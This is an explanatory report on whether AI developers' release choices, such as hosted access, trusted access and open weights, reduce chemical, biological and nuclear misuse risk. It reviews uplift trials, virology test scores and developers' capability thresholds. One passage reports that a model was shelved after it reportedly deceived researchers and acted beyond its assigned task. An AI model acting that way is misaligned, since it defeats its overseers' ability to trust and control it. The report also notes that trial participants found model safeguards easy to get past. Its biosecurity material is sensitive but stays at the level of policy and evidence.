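# Can AI developers' release decisions reduce chemical, biological and nuclear misuse risk?

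## What is a release decision, and what is claimed for it?

A release decision is an AI developer's choice of whether to make a model available, to whom, in what form and with which safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and other developers make this choice for every model they train, and much of it depends on business considerations such as price, demand and spare computing capacity. But a model that helps a biologist design an experiment may also help someone who wants a weapon, and the leading companies now restrict some of their most capable models partly for that reason. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a Georgetown University research centre's notice of a TIME article, gives GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as examples and raises the question of who should govern access to such systems.

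Some arms control scholars think release decisions can change the risk from weapons of mass destruction, even before governments have written any rules. The argument for this view starts with where a model runs.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, and turns the result back into text. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. By the end, the weights hold whatever the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, programming and chemistry, along with any trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can copy them.

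Most people never handle those files. They use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a partner's computers. They send requests over the internet and get back only the answers. Because every request passes through machines it controls, the developer can filter requests and answers, keep a log, and switch the model off. This arrangement is called structured access, a name that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to the researcher Toby Shevlane.

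Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, for example, on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests or answers for signs of misuse. They sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users received a notice when this happened. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of them. It also required all traffic to be kept for 30 days so that its staff could look for attacks spread across many requests. Developers also choose how much to log. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company let eligible business customers use the next version, Fable 5.1, without retention while it built a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage.

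On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to the company statement quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison, a programmer, was running a script that greeted the model once a minute that evening. The script got its last reply just before 9:58pm and an error message at 9:59pm. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with an extra classifier.

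A developer can do none of this once it has published a model's weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, so it is called an open-weight model. Requests no longer pass through the developer's machines, so the developer cannot filter or log them, and deleting its own copy does not affect anyone else's. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that misuse of downloadable models is hard to track and that downloading a model makes its safety controls easier to weaken or disable. The largest models need more computing power than a home computer has, so hardware and money limit who can run them, but the developer does not control those limits.

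A developer can also lose control of a model by accident. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### The range of choices

The labels "open" and "closed" are therefore too crude. Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the two-way split a false dichotomy. For weapons risk, distinguishing five release choices is enough.

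The most restrictive release decision is not to release a model. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The reported reasons were attempts to deceive researchers during internal testing and actions beyond the assigned task, and were unrelated to weapons (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

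A developer may instead let only its own staff use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company kept internal. It paused even this access after failures that its earlier tests had not caught, and later restored part of it.

Developers can also release a model only to vetted users, an approach called trusted access. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to qualified business customers in the United States in April 2026 and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. To qualify, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, maintain controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

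Most people use these systems through a public release with safeguards. Fable 5.1 is an example, and it shows why a release decision is about a form of access more than about a model. Anthropic offers the same model as Mythos 5.1 to vetted cybersecurity specialists and life scientists, with looser safeguards in their own field. The company has kept this pattern since, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to a verification programme for the advanced capabilities.

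In the most open releases, the developer publishes the model's weights. One such model, Qwen 3.8 27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, is small enough that Willison was running it on a laptop in November 2026. Some developers also publish their training data and source code, but the weights matter most for misuse because an outsider can't run the model without them.

A developer can tighten or withdraw access to a hosted model, or publish its weights later, but it cannot take published weights back. For that reason, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests starting with hosted access, when the developer can still update or shut down every copy, and releasing weights only if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. The best-known early case of staged release is OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI released it in four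 sizes, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion, between February and November 2019, because it worried that the larger versions would help people fake news stories, impersonate others by email and automate abuse. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), reported minimal evidence of misuse over those nine months. Some outside researchers approved of the caution and others dismissed it (The Decoder, *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*).

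### Weapons, uplift and three kinds of user

The fears about GPT-2 concerned spam and disinformation. Developers today also assess a graver category of risk, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). The term refers both to the weapons and to the risk that someone makes or uses them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists CBRN with cyber offence and loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability the company estimates before deployment. Arms control scholars more often write of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a term with much the same meaning.

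Proliferation means the spread of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or of the materials and knowledge for making them, to states or groups that did not have them before. Anthropic also uses the word for AI when it warns of the proliferation of advanced AI capabilities through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

A model's uplift to a weapon-maker is how much better the person does at a task with the model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. If a chatbot recites a textbook passage on toxins that a search engine could find in a minute, the uplift is close to zero. The same model's uplift also varies with what the user already knows and has.

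It helps to distinguish three kinds of user. The first is the novice, who has no relevant training and little equipment. Novices are the concern in what arms control writers call the "bomb in a cave", the fear that AI could help a terrorist group overcome obstacles that have so far stopped it. A novice needs help with nearly everything, including recognizing wrong answers, and is likely to rely on whatever model is easiest to access.

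The trained scientist already has the basics, and perhaps a laboratory, and would want a model for the hard specialised steps or to save time. A filter that checks only the text of a query cannot always detect misuse by such a person because, as Anthropic points out, the same queries can be beneficial from a biology researcher and dangerous from a malicious one. Trusted access programmes try to address this by checking the person and the institution.

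A state programme has teams of specialists, money, materials and time. It may also gain from AI, but a public chatbot's refusal is a smaller obstacle to it because it can run open-weight models on its own hardware or pay for its own model. State programmes are also the hardest of the three to monitor. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers of GPT-2 by skill and resources. They could follow the less skilled groups on public forums, but judged state-sponsored groups notoriously difficult to monitor.

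How much an AI model's advice helps depends as much on the kind of weapon as on the kind of user. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, precision manufacturing and a means of delivery, which advice cannot supply. Biological weapons depend more on knowledge and technique. But someone still has to carry out the advice in a laboratory, so experiments are needed to measure the uplift.

### The argument in five premises

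Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models "can directly affect" the risks from weapons of mass destruction. They also argue that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations, citing the literature on the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to lag behind technology. All three work on the spread of weapons at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, and they published the article in the July/August issue of *Arms Control Today*.

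Much of the article explains why Shaw and colleagues expect so little from the usual institutions. Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can define and count, such as missiles and warheads, whereas AI acts through the systems it changes. The treaties are also weak. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear arms, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. That spring's review conference of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document, after negotiators had removed all mention of AI from the draft. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no effective means of verification. Private companies develop the new capabilities, often before regulators understand them, and Shaw and colleagues argue that once a capability is released, there is less room for restraint. They want restraint to begin while the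 technology is still taking shape, and they have launched a series of meetings, the Asilomar Process, to bring laboratories, governments and weapons experts together.

They want companies to work with governments, not replace them, and they describe the process as a way to strengthen the existing treaties. They worry about misuse by outsiders, but they give as much weight to AI in nuclear command and control, and to purpose-built systems that might help nuclear-armed states design better warheads. A decision about who may use a commercial chatbot has little effect on those last two risks.

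"Directly affect" covers both raising and lowering the risk. It is fairly easy to accept that a careless release could raise it. It is a stronger claim that a careful release lowers the risk compared with what would have happened anyway, and this holds only if all of the following are true.

1. Models give real help. Someone trying to make a weapon gets further with the model than with the internet, books and colleagues. Otherwise, withholding the model withholds nothing of use.
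2. Developers can recognise this before release. They need tests that pick out a dangerous model in advance, without so many false alarms that they end up ignoring the results. With published weights there is no second chance.
3. Restricting access denies the help to some who would misuse it. It need not stop everyone. But the filters have to hold against people who are trying to get past them, and the vetting has to keep out at least some of the wrong applicants.
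4. The denial lasts long enough to matter. A rival may release a similar model, or someone may copy the abilities by distillation. How long is long enough depends on what defenders do with the time.
5. Developers move sooner than governments, and will in fact hold back. The first half is about speed and the second about motive. A company that could act within a day may still have strong commercial reasons not to.

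Very different kinds of evidence bear on each premise. Trials that compare people working with and without a model are evidence about the first premise, but they don't show how soon a competitor will catch up. Similarly, the quality of a filter doesn't show whether its owner will keep it on when sales suffer. A premise may also hold for a novice but not for a state, or for a pathogen but not for a nuclear warhead.

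The first four premises concern whether restricting a model reduces the danger at all, whoever orders the restriction, while the fifth concerns who can order it in time. If the fifth is false, restriction might still work, but someone other than the developer would have to make the decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* already proposes this, with tiers of access that regulators would administer instead of developers.

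## How much do current AI models help someone make such a weapon?

The first premise requires that models give a weapon-maker real help. Whether they do depends partly on the weapon, because missing knowledge is the main obstacle to making some weapons but only a minor one for others.

### What each weapon needs besides knowledge

The hardest part of a nuclear weapon to obtain is the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Highly enriched uranium requires an enrichment plant, and plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to process the spent fuel. These facilities are large and expensive, take years to build and are hard to hide from satellites and inspectors. The basic physics has been public for decades, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. An AI model that taught a novice all the physics would still leave them without fissile material.

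A state that can afford the plants may gain more from AI. Allison and Herzog, in a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, describe a race between technologies that help a state build a weapon in secret and technologies that help others detect it. They expect AI to speed up the first kind, partly by substituting for scarce expertise. In their simulations, detection improves only in steps, so others become less certain to notice a secret programme in time. The simulations use assumed rates of progress and do not measure how much any existing model helps.

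Advice matters somewhat more for chemical weapons. The maker needs precursors, the ingredients of the final agent, and the Chemical Weapons Convention and national export controls cover many of them. The maker must also produce a highly toxic substance in quantity without being poisoned. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, a lot of money and its own plant when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than one might expect given the cult's resources.

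The materials for biological weapons are easier to get. Ordinary suppliers sell laboratory equipment for research and medicine, and companies make DNA to order, although many check what customers are buying. Living agents also multiply, so the maker does not need an industrial plant to produce tonnes of them. But most people lack the knowledge of what to do and the skill to do it. Aum Shinrikyo also tried biological weapons, with the same money and some trained staff, but caused no known deaths with them.

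Withholding knowledge could therefore matter most in biology, where other barriers are lowest and a contagious agent could do the most damage. Developers have done most of their testing in biology for a similar reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, says the company prioritizes biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones. OpenAI then uses the biology results to rate the model for both.

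### What the test scores mean

The main reason to suspect that AI could supply the missing knowledge is that models do very well on biology tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. After review, editing and trials on non-experts, 322 remained, 221 of them with an image.

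Each question describes a laboratory situation and, in the usual format, offers four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. This all-or-nothing scoring helps explain why expert virologists average only about 22%, even with internet access and questions from their own specialities.

OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% in early 2025. It outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to an article from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Scores have since risen to about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, gives a score of about 61% for the newest OpenAI model, against an expert baseline of 21.6%.

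SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological classifiers and left out any questions the model refused. The 61% therefore measures what the model knows, and an ordinary user would get less of that knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test but lower on two of SecureBio's other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological ability.

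A model that beats most virologists on a virology test may not give a beginner the help a virologist could. An expert wrote each test question, so it already contains the relevant facts in the right vocabulary, and the model only has to select the correct statements from those listed. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter, describe them to the model, judge the answer and then carry it out by hand.

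Even a modest change in test format can affect how a model compares with experts. GPT-6 Astra scored well above OpenAI's expert threshold on the virology questions. OpenAI also gave it 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, with no answers to choose from. It scored 41%, or 45% if every refusal counts as a success, which is below OpenAI's threshold of 54% for that test. That threshold is the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience.

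Real laboratory evidence is also messier than test material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, points out that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers. Everyday work involves failed experiments, unclear images and observations that conflict. ("Wet lab" is the usual term for a laboratory where people handle biological samples, as opposed to working on a computer.)

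Test scores also stop showing which models are more dangerous once every new model passes. The research group Epoch AI found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk, although the virology test was an exception at the time. To find out whether a model's knowledge is useful to people, researchers have to watch people use the model.

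### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers, most of whom worked at the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

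Participants had eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, to complete five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions, so participants had to find out how to do each task and pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

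The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence of a benefit, but nine successes in total are too few to be good evidence against one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial with such a low success rate would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate.

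The individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at some of them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at all but the final step of assembling the DNA.

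To learn more from these partial results, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. It estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this type. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though no benefit is still possible and a very large one is unlikely. In its plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team is fairly confident that the models had no large effect but says that a larger sample would be needed to estimate the effect precisely.

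Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. In the AI group, 40% never gave a model a picture of their work.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

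This trial is reassuring if the novices failed because they lacked manual skill, which a better chatbot won't give them. That would explain how they could fail even with a model that can answer their questions correctly. But they may instead have failed because the models of 2025 gave bad advice, in which case the result will stop being reassuring as models improve.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out. Their team, from SecureBio and the US research institute RAND, concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable way to join them, which is a reasoning problem that a language model ought to be good at.

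According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them finished the task, so the success rate for the manual part could have been as high as 41%. The original analysis had made it look as if most people failed at the bench, because it recorded 56 of the 60 as having chosen the right materials. Many of those 56 had ordered other pieces along with the right ones.

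That figure probably overstates how well novices would do with a correct plan, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. But it gives a rough idea of the difference better advice might have made. If all 60 had started with a correct plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. They therefore expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift. Nobody has published one, so the size of the increase is a guess.

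### Novices at a computer

The benefit is much clearer for tasks that need no manual work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems related to biosecurity. (*In silico* means done on a computer.) The sets included the Virology Capabilities Test and longer tasks that took up to 13 hours.

In the study, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months. They alternated between having AI and having only the internet, so each person's answers with AI could be compared with their answers without it. A second group of 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did the longer coding tasks, each either with or without AI.

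Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts using the internet on three of the four tests that had scores from such experts.

The multiplier can make these people seem more competent than they became. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the underlying accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those rounded rates give a ratio of about 3.4, while the published multiplier is an estimate from a statistical model. With either ratio, novices using AI still got most of the problems wrong. Those errors matter more for someone who has to get a long procedure right than for someone who can check their work and try again.

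The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. People overruled good answers or asked for less than the model could give. The trial is therefore a poor guide to the most a model could help an attacker, who could learn to defer to it. Poor use of the models may also explain why the laboratory result was so much weaker. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in testing language models and writing prompts, whereas Hong's had a four-hour introduction.

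The models' safeguards don't seem to have slowed the participants much. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse from the models. The participants used mid-2025 products, and developers have since added stronger filters.

A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares this result with the laboratory trial and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The two experiments are consistent if AI mainly helps with planning and diagnosis, and planning is only part of what a weapon-maker has to do.

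### Planning an attack on paper

Several researchers have tested the planning part by asking people to write a plan for making or using a biological weapon and having experts grade it. Early studies mostly found no significant benefit from using a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the studies since 2023, including a RAND exercise by Mouton, Lucas and Guest published in 2024. Fifteen teams planned attacks, some using a language model and the web and others using only the web, and their plans did not differ significantly in quality. OpenAI ran a similar test that year with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With access to GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

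These two studies, which people still cite as evidence that AI adds little, tested models that are now several generations old. By 2025 Anthropic was measuring larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, though the groups were small.

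The most striking result for trained people comes from Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates worked on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those without it. The difference was statistically significant, although the trial had only 33 participants. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

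A score of 0.64 is hard to interpret because a plan can earn most of the marks and still fail at one essential step. But someone making a real weapon would not stop after one draft. A trained biologist could test the plan, find the step that fails and ask the model about it, which none of these trials allowed.

In the most recent trial, the developer Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. They had help from either Reflection's own model Beam, before its release in November 2026, or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), people using Beam produced fewer plans that scored any marks, and their best plan scored lower than the best from the Kimi group. The sample was too small for the difference to be statistically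 significant, and nobody carried out the plans.

Reflection asked about marginal risk, the danger that a new model adds to what people can already get. That is the right question for a single release decision. But a new model may add no marginal risk only because an equally helpful one is already available, so the result is weak evidence of how much either model helps compared with having no model.

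### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The importance of the planning results depends on how much tacit knowledge the lab work requires. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as recognising healthy cells by eye or keeping a sample free of contamination. If making a weapon requires a lot of it, a model that communicates in text can give only limited help.

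Brent and McKelvey, of RAND, argued in 2025 that safety assessments relied too heavily on the tacit knowledge barrier, because a model can put into words much of what a person needs to succeed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) agree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four colleagues who together have about 60 years of laboratory experience. They point out that "tacit knowledge" covers very different things, from the basics that students learn to the refined judgement of a specialist. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basics, so most people's inexperience is a poor safeguard.

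Arnold and Mauroni took the opposite view in August 2026 in *War on the Rocks*, an online defence magazine, arguing that the scenarios in which AI leads to such attacks are implausible. Sceptics more broadly argue that a weapon takes a long series of steps, and that the public debate concentrates on getting information, the one step that a chatbot makes easier. Someone also has to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory, do the work without accident or detection, and turn the product into something that harms people on a large scale.

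The Cambridge trial gives both sides some support. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells with the internet and a lot of practice, although this was supposed to be a skill people could learn only from a mentor. That favours Brent and McKelvey, as does the popularity of YouTube, since videos can show what text can't describe. On the other hand, only about 6% of participants finished the three core tasks, in conditions far easier than a weapon-maker would face. They had a stocked laboratory, could send off their DNA for checking and get the results the next day, and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous process. However, an attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and four-hour sessions.

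Sceptics are right that having many steps makes a project more likely to fail, but it also means that a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. Suppose a project takes ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and the maker gets one try at each. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 90%, a gain that would be hard to detect in a small trial, the chance of completing all ten rises to about 35%, roughly three times as high.

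This arithmetic fails if AI doesn't help with one very hard step. If the chance of obtaining an essential material is one in a thousand, the overall chance of success can't be higher than that, however much a chatbot helps with the other nine steps. This is usually the case with nuclear weapons. For biological weapons, the key question is whether any such step remains for a patient person with a computer and some money. Brent, McKelvey and those who agree with them think basic laboratory skill is not such a step, and the Cambridge results give them some support. However, the Cambridge trial did not cover obtaining the materials or turning an agent into a weapon.

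### What nobody has measured

The laboratory evidence is already old. The Cambridge participants used models from the summer of 2025, before the large improvements of 2026, and mostly typed questions into a chat window. Current models can also work as agents that carry out long computer tasks on their own, so a novice would not have to ask the right questions. Reflection's laboratory trials with more capable models are still at an early stage.

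Published trials provide little evidence about chemical weapons. Almost all of the studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* concern biology, and OpenAI's practice of inferring a model's chemical rating from biology tests does not make up for the lack of chemical trials. States are the most plausible beneficiaries of AI help with nuclear weapons, and their weapons programmes will not take part in randomised trials.

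The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody appears to have published a trial comparing trained scientists' laboratory work with and without AI. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, and because they already succeed at routine tasks, a useful trial would have to give them difficult ones, which may be dangerous in this field. Yet they are probably the people AI would first bring within reach of a weapon, because they have the manual skills that novices lack and can tell when an answer is wrong and ask a better question.

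The indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic's trial suggests that a good model considerably improves biologists' plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, so a chemist or a bacteriologist might manage work that used to need a virologist. Evidence from everyday research is less alarming. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

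That report is about ordinary science, where work is often slowed by waiting for cells to grow or for a machine to become free. A biologist trying to make a weapon might be held up by something else, such as one unfamiliar technique. A model that explained it well could then help more than any average would suggest.

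## How does a developer decide that a model is too dangerous to release freely?

The second premise is that developers can recognise a dangerous model before they release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a procedure for this. The developer names a threat and sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which it says it will add protections. It then tests the model with its safeguards off, judges whether the model has reached the threshold, chooses protections to match, and releases the model or holds it back. A model that reaches the threshold can still be released. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models that they treated as dangerous in biology, with extra safeguards.

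### From a threat to a threshold

Developers begin with scenarios about who might try to make a weapon, what stops them now and how a model could help. Google DeepMind builds its scenarios from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement, and estimates how much harm each could cause. It calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

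These procedures cover nuclear weapons much less well than biological ones. OpenAI says the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could design, check, produce and spread a new agent without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise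 need.

OpenAI calls its equivalent thresholds High and Critical. In general, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, which includes people with more training than the beginners in the Cambridge trial. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

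Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets one main threshold for all CBRN weapons. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. This version also added a lower level for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. Neither level matches CB-2 or Critical, which mostly concern experts and well-funded teams.

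OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because a developer that compared each model only with its predecessor might find a small increase every time and never notice the total. Google DeepMind takes other models into account later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers its own release less likely to add much risk if a competitor's public model is just as capable and less well protected.

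All these definitions leave much to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's thresholds, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The word "significantly" in CB-1 is no more precise.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Refusals can hide what a model can do, so developers test a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. This helps them find out what someone could get from the model if its safeguards failed or a thief took its weights.

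Some tests are automated, so developers can easily repeat them on each new version, but others need people. For Mythos 5, Anthropic recruited biologists and chemists as red teamers, who try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they receive. It also ran a small chemistry trial, in which seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but the comparison group of three people was too small to establish its size.

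OpenAI sets a warning level for each automated test, often the score that an expert at the 80th percentile would get. It used four such tests to judge whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had reached High:

| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
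| Knowledge that people usually pick up only in the laboratory | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in scientists' own unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. On this measure, Astra exceeded three of the four warning levels, though it exceeded the third only because it refused so many questions. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, but said further laboratory trials might change that conclusion. Four harder tests, relevant to the Critical threshold, measure abilities useful for designing new agents. Astra stayed below the warning level on all four.

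Developers use judgment as well as test scores to decide. OpenAI says that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that a high score does not prove that it has. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the evidence and recommends safeguards. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the decision. Google DeepMind's framework assigns it to "the appropriate governance function", without further detail.

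### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model had reached the company's threshold. At the time, Anthropic sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. ASL-3 added classifiers that block such requests in real time, and security meant to stop sophisticated criminals and terrorist groups, but not states, from stealing the weights.

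Under Anthropic's rules at the time, a model needed the higher level, ASL-3, if it had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below, but the company started preparing ASL-3 because it expected a later model to need it. With Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, so it applied ASL-3. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

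Anthropic says it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2. One reason was that Sonnet 4 had helped people less than Opus 4 did in the weapon-planning trial. Critics objected that Anthropic had published very little about this trial, including why it set the threshold where it did.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product rated High in biology. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

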